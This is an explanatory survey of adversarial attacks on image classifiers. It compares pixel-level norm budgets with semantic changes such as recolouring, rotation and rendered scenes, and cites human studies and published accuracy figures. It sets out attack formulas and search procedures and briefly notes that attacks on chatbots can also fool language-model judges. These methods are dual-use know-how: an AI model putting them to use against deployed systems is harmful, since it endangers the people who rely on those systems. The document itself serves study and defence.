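# Semantic modification spaces and detailed model outputs in adversarial attacks and defences

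## What an attack may change and what it can see

An adversarial attack tries to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output by altering its input. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and much of it concerns images. For example, an attacker may try to alter a photograph of a stop sign so that the model labels it a yield sign. What an attack can do depends mostly on which changes the attacker can search through and what the model returns after each try. The changes may be tiny adjustments to pixel values, or they may be ones that mean something to a person, such as a different camera angle, dimmer light or a reworded sentence. The model may return a label alone, or the numbers from which it derives the label.

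These are test-time attacks, aimed at a model that has finished training. Planting bad examples in the training data is a separate problem with its own literature. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) concentrates on test-time attacks because a driverless car's model has finished training by the time the car is on the road.

### From logits to a label

A neural-network classifier computes one raw number for each class. These numbers are its logits. Suppose that a network for three kinds of object receives a picture and computes 2.0 for "car", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.1 for "cow". The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

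p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and they add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "car". Softmax guarantees only that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so predictions with a probability of 0.66 are not necessarily right two times in three.

The scores are the probabilities or other confidence values that a model returns along with its label. The margin is the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class. In the example, the margin is 0.42 in probabilities and 1.0 in logits, and the label flips when it falls below zero. The logarithms of the probabilities are −0.42, −1.42 and −2.32, which are the logits minus the same constant. Anyone who receives a full set of log-probabilities therefore knows the difference between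 any two logits.

Detailed outputs matter to an attacker because they show the margin. A change that cuts the margin from 0.42 to 0.30 leaves the label at "car", so only an attacker who can read the scores can tell that the change brought the attack closer to success.

### Small changes and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output while the right answer stays the same. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. It is hard to check that the right answer has stayed the same, because no formula determines whether two pictures still show the same thing. In a 2018 talk, *Towards Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Jha says the ideal would be an oracle that returns 1 exactly when a person perceives two images as the same. Nobody understands human perception well enough to build one,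 so researchers instead check whether the images are close under some norm.

A norm measures the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a grey image of 1,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.32. Shifting one pixel by 0.3 gives a size of 0.3 under both norms. The two changes are nearly equal in L2 but differ by a factor of 30 in L-infinity, so which images count as close depends on the norm. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size stays under a fixed budget, usually written ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such metric perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it, and they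 adopt the common norms largely because earlier work had done so.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain that a budget too small to see can be enough because many small changes add up. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker may move every input by at most ε, the sum grows most when each input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is then ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum moves by more than 10, while the gap between "car" and "truck" above was only 1.0. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for small changes to add up in the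 same way.

Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies this idea in one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the model's parameters and L is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the model's answer for the correct label y gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that does. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. With an ε of 0.25 on the MNIST set of handwritten digits, a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. People can still read digits altered by that much, because the originals are almost pure black and white.

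Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects after each one:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π moves any image outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. For an L-infinity budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture is based on experiments with L-infinity budgets on small images, and they left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

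### One definition for both kinds of search

Nothing in PGD says what the allowed set must be. Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, a 2020 revision of the 2018 paper under the same title, give a definition that leaves it open. Starting from an input x, the attacker looks for an input x* that meets three constraints:

1. Admissibility: x* belongs to X̃, the set of inputs that the attacker may use.
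2. Distance: D(μ(x, x*), α) holds, where μ measures how far x* is from x and α is the limit.
3. Target behaviour: A(x, x*, β) holds, meaning that the model's behaviour has changed in the way the attacker wants by at least β.

The attacker can turn this into an optimisation problem either by looking for the smallest α that still produces the wanted behaviour or by fixing the distance and maximising β. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the definition and used it to restate nineteen published attacks and verification methods. Three of these examples show how much attacks can differ while fitting the same definition.

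| | Minimal L2 attack (Szegedy and others, 2013) | PGD | Search through a renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible inputs | any image with pixel values from 0 to 1 | any array of pixel values | images that a renderer R can draw from a scene description s |
| Distance | ‖x* − x‖₂ ≤ α, with α as small as possible | ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε | a measure μ between scene descriptions |
| Target behaviour | the model outputs a chosen label | the loss reaches at least β | the whole system violates its specification φ |

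In the two norm attacks, nearly any array of numbers satisfies the admissibility constraint, so only the distance limit keeps the picture recognisable. With the renderer, the admissibility constraint keeps it recognisable instead, because everything the renderer draws is a picture of some road with some car on it. Moving a car one metre to the left changes only one coordinate in the scene description, but it changes thousands of pixels, some by nearly the full range from 0 to 1, which no ordinary norm budget would allow.

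The renderer does not fully fit the template. The general definition measures distance from a starting input, but the renderer's entry measures distance between failures, because the aim is a varied collection of them. The printed condition sets an upper limit on this distance, whereas variety would call for a lower limit. The renderer's column also differs from the other two in both its search space and its goal, which is a failure of the whole system rather than a wrong label. These two changes need not occur together. DeepXplore, a 2017 testing tool in the same survey, alters images by brightness and occlusion but looks only for cases where several models that agreed on the original disagree on the altered version.

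None of the three constraints refers to the true label, so whoever sets up the search has to choose X̃ and μ so that the label stays the same. If they choose badly, the attack will count as successful on inputs where the model was right to change its prediction.

### What comes back to the attacker

The three constraints also leave out how the attacker finds x*, which depends on access to the model. From least to most, the usual levels are:

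1. The label only. An attack that works from the final decision alone is decision-based.
2. A ranked list of the top k labels, without numbers.
3. Scores for the top k classes and nothing about the rest.
4. A probability, log-probability or logit for every class. An attack that uses returned scores to choose its next query is score-based.
5. Grey-box access, meaning queries together with some inside knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters, or the structure of a defence.
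6. White-box access to the architecture and parameters, which lets the attacker compute gradients directly, as FGSM and PGD require.

People usually call the first four levels "black-box", but the term covers different kinds of access. In the 2018 survey by Dreossi and colleagues, a black-box attacker can ask only for labels. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, describe the typical black-box attacker as one who sees the network's full output on as many inputs as they like, and they define narrower settings because real services are more restrictive. Even in their "label-only" setting, as *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes it, the attacker receives k labels in order of probability, which is a single label only when k is 1. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial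 Attacks*, avoided this ambiguity by sorting attacks according to the information they use. The current taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, keeps "black-box" as the general term and divides it into score-based and decision-based attacks.

An attacker in any of these settings may have a query budget, which is the number of inputs they can send before the service cuts them off or the bill grows too large. They may also use transfer, which means building a substitute model, attacking it with full access and trying the result on the real target. Transfer works because different models often make the same mistakes. White-box access is rare outside the laboratory, but researchers assume it when they test a defence because it shows how the defence holds up against the worst case.

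An attack's search space and its level of access to the model are separate choices. Brendel and colleagues search pixel values using only the model's output labels, while PGD searches them using gradients. An attacker who rotates an image or rearranges a scene may also have any level of access, from labels alone to the full parameters.

### Where the subject comes from

The study of attacks on classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when two groups showed how to defeat the linear classifiers in spam filters. Jha recalls that spammers added "good words" to their emails, among other tricks. They were already making changes that had meaning in the application, adding words rather than slightly shifting a list of numbers. Numerical attacks took over in 2013, when two teams independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples,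 one of them against deep image classifiers. FGSM followed in 2014 and PGD in 2017.

By 2018 Dreossi and colleagues thought the field had drifted too far from the systems that use these models, and they made four proposals. First, attacks should search a semantic modification space, the set of inputs reachable by changes that could arise naturally in the application. For a driving model, these are changes to the three-dimensional scene around the car, including the position and appearance of other vehicles. Second, analysts should write system-level specifications, which are formal requirements on the behaviour of the whole system. Such specifications are needed because many wrong labels do no harm, as a simulated braking system illustrated. Third, developers should use the failures found by the search to retrain the model. Fourth, the rest of the system should use the model's confidence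 as well as its label. Jha's slides give the example of a detector that assigns "car" a confidence of 49%. A vehicle that applies a 50% threshold keeps going, but one that uses the confidence itself can slow down.

That last proposal recommends releasing more of the model's output. The black-box attacker in the same paper sees only labels, so the question of what happens when attackers also see the confidence values does not arise. In the 2020 revision, confidence is no longer a separate proposal but part of the training loss.

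The 2018 paper argues for semantic search but grants that arbitrary modifications are "indeed worth considering with a security mind set", and it uses the semantic space only to set priorities for design and analysis. Seshia and colleagues repeat this in 2020 but also argue that robustness to pixel-level changes is unnecessary where those changes cause no system-level failure, and that developers of small embedded devices can save resources by leaving it out. This stronger claim depends on a specification that lists every failure that matters and an analysis that covers the inputs an attacker can send. An attacker who can write pixel values straight into the camera feed is not limited to images a real scene could produce.

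## Why small changes and meaning-preserving changes are different sets

Norm budgets and semantic spaces are both meant to let an attacker change the input without changing its true label. A perfect norm budget would include every change that keeps the meaning (necessity) and no change that alters it (sufficiency). *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) frames the problem this way and argues that the common norms fail both conditions.

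### Harmless changes outside the budget

Consider a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse", "ship" and "truck". Each image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that someone brightens a picture of a ship by adding 0.1 to every number, and that no pixel was so bright already that it goes over 1. The L-infinity size of this change is 0.1, and its L2 size is

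√(3,072 × 0.1²) = 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5

The usual budgets for this dataset are 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The brightened picture exceeds the first by a factor of three and the second by a factor of eleven, but still shows the same ship. Under the L2 budget, an attacker could brighten the whole picture by only 0.009, or about two of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image.

Changing an image's brightness moves it along a straight line in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the norm ball contains a short piece of that line. Almost all other points in the ball correspond to pixel changes that no change in lighting would produce. The line and the ball therefore overlap, but neither contains the other.

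Moving the object changes the numbers in a picture even more, as with the car in the rendered road scene. Sharif and colleagues measured the changes in two small pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, that another team had rotated and shifted slightly. People still see a dog and a horse, but a network labelled them a cat and a truck. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers had changed. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87, out of a possible 1.

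### Changes of meaning inside the budget

Raising the budget until the brightened ship fits also lets in images whose meaning has changed. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to sort 25 small images into ten classes. One group saw the original images, another saw adversarial examples built to fool only a network, and a third saw images built to fool both the network and people. The two altered sets were at about the same distance from the originals. The table gives the share of answers that matched the true label.

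| Size of the change | Originals | Built to fool the network | Built to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of pixels changed, on average (handwritten digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity distance of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The two CIFAR-10 budgets are only just large enough to admit a picture brightened by 0.1, which is a harmless change, yet they also admit images that people often misread. These budgets are twelve times and three times the usual ones, so the study doesn't show whether the usual budgets admit such images too. Sharif and colleagues say a smaller budget might exclude every image that misleads people, but might also stop attacks from finding real adversarial examples.

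A second experiment tested budgets that researchers were already using for the MNIST handwritten digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes that alter the true label while the model's answer stays the same. If f is the model and O is an oracle that returns the label a person would give, an invariance adversarial example x* meets three conditions:

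f(x*) = f(x),  O(x*) ≠ O(x),  ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

An ordinary adversarial example reverses the first two conditions. The model is wrong in both cases, but in an invariance attack it is wrong because its output stayed the same when the correct answer changed.

Tramèr and colleagues built such images automatically by taking a digit, finding the image of a different digit that came closest to it after small rotations and shifts, and making the original more like that image while staying within the budget. One of them also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of images and hand editing on 26%. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

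They ran these images through a network with a certified defence, one backed by a mathematical proof. The proof guaranteed that for 87% of test images the network would give the original label under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic images at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time, and on the hand-edited images only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's label stays constant, and in many of these images the right label had changed.

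Training against norm attacks made this failure more common. Among the images that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's labels on 33%, while a network trained with PGD at that budget matched none. The sample is small, but the pattern held across a range of training budgets, and even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that norm-robust classifiers were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones.

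A model can be too stable, keeping the same prediction when the true label changes, and still score well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a simplified task. The first number in each input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second number is +1 or −1 and, in the tidied data used for training and testing, almost always has the same sign as the first. A model that uses only the second number keeps its prediction under any shift of up to 0.99, although a shift of just over 0.5 to the first number changes the true label. Ordinary test data rarely reveal this mistake because the two signs almost always match. In MNIST, the count of bright pixels is a similar feature. It does not make a digit an 8, but it helps to identify one and survives large changes.

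The digits in the dataset also lie far apart in L-infinity, which made large budgets look safe. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares a 7 and a 9 that are close in L1, the sum of the absolute changes, but differ by 0.996 in L-infinity. The edited digits lie between such images, where the dataset has no examples.

### Why no choice of budget removes the problem

Tramèr and colleagues give an argument that does not depend on MNIST. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a member of another class. If the norm ranks images differently from people, another image can be more than ε* away from x and still have the same meaning, as may be true of the brightened ship. A model trained with a budget of ε* or less may misclassify that image. A model that is robust beyond ε* has to misclassify the nearest image of the other class, so one budget cannot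 prevent both errors.

A better measure of distance would solve this if it placed every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure, one could classify every new image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and assigning the new image the label of the nearest example.

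Alternatives to norms can also give high similarity scores to images whose meaning differs and low scores to images whose meaning is the same. Sharif and colleagues tried structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of image quality on which 1 means identical. Two portraits that differed only in having the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig swapped scored 0.95, while one of the portraits scored 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself. A slightly rotated image of a horse scored 0.36 against the original.

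### Images that people cannot read either

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the 8/255 that researchers use for photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even 8/255 can be too large to preserve an image's meaning. They trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10 and fitted curves to the results, which predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% however large the network and dataset became. To find out why, they examined the images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network had classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly, leaving 2,629 failures.

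Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the right label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

If people get credit for the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. A classifier that scored 100% on this benchmark would therefore have to give labels that people do not see in the pictures. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

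The human evidence is weak because all three raters were co-authors of the paper, and the images are so small that the raters misread some of the clean versions too, although they did 25% worse on the attacked ones. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so the 90% figure doesn't estimate how well people would resist attacks aimed at them. Of the 2,629 failures, 1,902 were on valid images, so most of the network's shortfall is a real weakness. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still described robustness to norm-bounded changes as largely unsolved.

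### Whether real attackers stay within a small budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that even a perfect measure of what people can notice would rarely describe what attackers have to do. They sorted attackers by the limits they face and looked for a realistic case of each type.

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input and must alter it so that nobody could tell it from the original. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case.
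- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker must keep the content of a given input but may alter it visibly. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright detection, and their viewers put up with it.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that looks or sounds ordinary, such as a television advertisement that triggers a voice assistant.
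- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may build an input from scratch as long as it delivers its payload, as with spam or malware.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers imagine an attacker who subtly changes a sign so that driverless cars misread it. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Designers of driverless cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over.

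Gilmer and colleagues also tested an attacker who ignores the budget. They took the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget, and required only that the digit remain clear. Changing the background pixels reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, finding an error in a median of six queries. The attacker needed no access to the network's parameters or training data.

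Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches, and failing to find a case in 2018 does not prove that none exists. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, also disagreed with part of the paper. The others argued that a defence which makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs should count as less secure, since an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until one fails. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less in security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM, for example, reaches very few of the possible images, but those it reaches are very likely to cause errors on most undefended models.

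### Why researchers still use norm balls

Defenders of norm bounds mostly accept these criticisms. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that the norm-bounded attacker is highly limited and matches real threats imperfectly. They value the setting because it is precise enough for an experiment to refute a claimed defence. They also argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, so robustness within the norm bound is a minimum requirement.

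That argument assumes that the realistic attacker can also make the small changes. This is true of someone who uploads an image file, but someone who can only repaint a car does not control each pixel separately. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm bounds but acknowledges the objection that they give attackers too much control over the input as well as too little freedom. The argument also assumes that the ball contains no change of meaning. This is false on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, where a model that always agreed with people would fail the test.

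A norm ball also makes proof possible. Mangal and colleagues define a model F as locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x)

Every term in this statement is exactly defined, so a program can sometimes prove it for a given x, and no later attack within the ball can overturn the proof. An accuracy reported without a proof holds only until someone finds a better attack. No equally exact statement exists for "every x′ with the same meaning as x".

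Exact budgets also make results easier to compare, though a leaderboard can make these comparisons look more reliable than they are. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that a slightly larger or smaller budget can change the result of a comparison between models, and recommends plotting robustness over a range of budgets.

Rando and colleagues describe the norm ball as a necessary but insufficient condition that at least allowed quantitative comparison. Attacks that try to get harmful text out of a chatbot have no such bound, so researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. These judges are less accurate than people, and attackers can fool them too. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the cases that the judge misses. A model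 that judges whether two inputs mean the same thing could fail in the same ways.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied how attacks distribute an L1 budget across an image. Their CIFAR-10 budget was 4, which allows changing four numbers by the full range or 400 numbers by 0.01. Brightening the ship by 0.1 is a change of L1 size 307. They limited how far any single number could move, to 32/255 or less, and let the attacks adjust to the limit as they ran. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the limited attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median size of the largest single change fell by 80%. Successful attacks with the same budget can therefore look quite different. On some ImageNet models, the limited attacks also scored as closer to the original on two learned measures of image distance,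 though Shirian and colleagues do not treat this as proof that people would notice less.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied p in the general Lp norm, (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the familiar L1 and L2 norms. Low values of p favour changes concentrated in a few pixels. Values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrated and smooth changes, though the best value depended on the model and the dataset. Both studies describe pixel changes more precisely but don't establish whether the altered picture still means the same thing.

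### The two kinds of space compared

Who can make a change often matters as much as its size, and people can make many semantic changes without editing the image file. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on pixel values from physical attacks, which must work under different lighting and viewing angles and within the limits of printing.

| | Norm ball | Semantic modification space |
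|---|---|---|
| Dimension | One for every number in the input: 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image | One for every adjustable property: one for brightness, three for a rotation with a shift in two directions. Free rewording has no fixed number |
| How to check membership | Compute the norm of the change and compare it with ε | Check that each property is within its permitted range. A person or a second model still has to judge whether the whole range keeps the true label |
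| Who could make the change | Someone who can write exact values into the file or the camera feed | Depending on the property, someone who can move an object, change the light, edit a video or reword a message |
| What a successful defence would prove | The model's answer stays the same for every input in the ball around each certified input. The answer is right only if the true label also stays the same | The model's answer stays the same for every permitted setting of the listed properties. Properties left off the list remain untested, as do real conditions that the simulation gets wrong |

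## Search spaces written as rules: colour, geometry, 3D scenes and program code

A meaningful change is easiest to search when someone can write it as a formula with adjustable settings:

x* = T(x; θ),  θ ∈ Θ

T is a fixed transformation, θ is the list of its settings, and Θ is the range of settings that the attacker may use. The formulas for FGSM and PGD used θ for the model's parameters, but here the model stays fixed and θ belongs to the transformation. To brighten a picture, for instance, T adds one number b to every value in the image and clips the results to between 0 and 1, so θ consists of b alone. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the settings with the highest loss:

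max over θ ∈ Θ of L(T(x; θ), y)

Whoever chooses T and Θ still has to make sure that no setting changes the true label.

### Carrying the gradient back to the settings

When T is differentiable, the chain rule gives the effect of each setting on the loss:

∂L/∂θ_j = Σ_i (∂L/∂x*_i) · (∂x*_i/∂θ_j)

The first factor is the image gradient that FGSM uses. The second is how much the i-th number in the image changes as the j-th setting changes. For brightness, the second factor is 1 wherever the image is not clipped, so the derivative is the sum of the image gradients.

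This sum helps explain why meaningful changes usually have to be larger than pixel changes. FGSM changes each number in whichever direction raises the loss. Brightening moves all the numbers the same way, so positive and negative gradients partly cancel. Suppose the 3,072 gradients of a 32 by 32 colour image all have size g and random signs. An FGSM step of ε raises the loss by about 3,072 × g × ε. Brightening or darkening by ε typically raises it by about √3,072 × g × ε, or 55 × g × ε, so the attacker needs a change about 55 times as large to raise the loss by the same amount. Real gradients are not random, but any rule that ties many pixels together limits the attacker's ability to choose a separate direction for each number.

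Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, give a recipe for converting an ordinary gradient attack into a semantic one. The attacker perturbs the settings instead of the pixels and uses the chain rule wherever the original attack needs a gradient. Iterated FGSM becomes

θ^(k+1) = θ^k + α · sign( Jᵀ ∇ₓL )

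where J is the table of derivatives ∂x_i/∂θ_j.

Distance is harder to define for a list of settings than for pixel values, which share one scale. The list may mix angles, positions and colours, and Jain and colleagues concede that a single function may not measure distance across all of them. They gave each kind of setting its own step size. They chose these sizes before running the attack, after three viewers had independently inspected the resulting images for realism.

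### Searching without a gradient

Sometimes the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or T contains a step with no useful derivative. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate each derivative by finite differences, moving one setting slightly up and then slightly down and comparing the losses:

∂L/∂θ_j ≈ [L(θ_j + h/2) − L(θ_j − h/2)] / h

Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries per setting. A rotation with a shift in two directions needs six queries, while a full pixel gradient for a 32 by 32 colour image would need 6,144.

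When there are only a few settings, the attacker can also cover nearly all the possibilities with a grid search, which tests every combination of evenly spaced values. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles make 775 combinations, but ten settings with five values each would make nearly ten million.

Random search scales better. If a fraction p of the allowed settings fools the model, k independent draws find at least one such setting with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten draws succeed 89% of the time when p is 20%, but only about 10% of the time when p is 1%.

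Low-discrepancy sampling spreads points more evenly than random sampling, which reduces gaps and clusters. A common choice is the Halton sequence, which runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on for the first setting and uses thirds and ninths in the same way for the second. Seshia and colleagues used low-discrepancy sampling to vary a car's position and the brightness of a simulated road scene.

### Colour

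Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, used a rule with just two settings. They described each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers), and shifted the first two by the same amount across the whole image:

hue* = (hue + δ_H) mod 1
saturation* = clip(saturation + δ_S, 0, 1)
value* = value

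Moving an orange pixel's hue a third of the way round the colour wheel turns it green, changing its red, green and blue values from 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The red value changes by 0.6, about nineteen times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255.

The search made up to 1,000 random tries per image, using only the model's predicted label. Each try drew a hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation shift from a range that started at zero and widened with every try, so the search tended to find images whose saturation had changed little. The accuracy of VGG16, an image classifier, fell from 93.6% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 5.7%. It misclassified more than 14% of the images on the first try, which changed only the hue. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, with its accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

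Hosseini and Poovendran justify the rule by "shape bias", people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. This justification is plausible for CIFAR-10, where a green horse is still a horse, but they did not test it by asking people to label the altered images. The same rule would be useless for a model that classifies traffic lights, because a shift in hue changes the correct label.

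A recoloured image can also keep its label but have obviously unnatural colours. *ColorFool* (2019) points out that even small shifts in hue and saturation can produce such colours. Its black-box attack recolours an image selectively, avoiding regions where people are sensitive to colour, such as a person in the scene.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, used a much more flexible rule, a single function f that maps every colour to a new one:

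(x₁, …, x_n) → (f(x₁), …, f(x_n))

ReColorAdv applies one function f to the colour x_i of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. This preserves outlines and shading and lets colours change more before anyone notices. The attack finds f by PGD. Laidlaw and Feizi worked mainly with red, green and blue values and with CIELUV, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look, because the conversion to hue and saturation has abrupt jumps in its derivative that make it poorly suited to gradient methods.

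They stored f as a lattice of colours and interpolated between the lattice points. In the red, green and blue version, the lattice has 25 × 25 × 25 points with three adjustable numbers each, or 46,875 in total. A semantic search space can therefore have many more dimensions than the image, which has 3,072 for CIFAR-10. f may not move any colour by more than 0.1 in any channel, about three times the usual per-pixel limit, and a penalty discourages neighbouring colours from moving differently. Since few pixels in a photograph match exactly, the penalty probably does more to keep the picture natural than the rule that equal colours stay equal.

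On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of ResNet-32, a small image classifier, from 92.2% to 3.0% when it altered colours in the CIELUV colour space, and to 5.9% when it altered red, green and blue values. Converting the images to grey before classification did not protect the classifier, because the attack could still alter brightness. The accuracy of a network trained on grey images fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

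Recolouring is also more effective when combined with small pixel changes, because the combination reaches images that neither attack can reach alone. For example, if two pixels both have the value 0.8, an attacker who may darken the whole image by 10% and then adjust each pixel by up to 0.03 can change them to 0.75 and 0.72. The second pixel has moved by 0.08, which is too far for the pixel attack, and the two pixels now differ, which uniform darkening alone cannot achieve. In the experiments, a network trained against pixel changes of up to 8/255 kept 30.6% accuracy under those changes and 50.6% under recolouring, but only 8.9% under both together.

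### Rotation and shifting

For geometry, T moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated each image by an angle r and then shifted it by δu and δv, so that the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos r − v sin r + δu
v′ = u sin r + v cos r + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of about 10% of the image's width and height, and compared several ways of searching over the angle and the two shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

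| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 transformations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Trying ten random transformations reduced it far more, and the grid search reduced it further still. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction.

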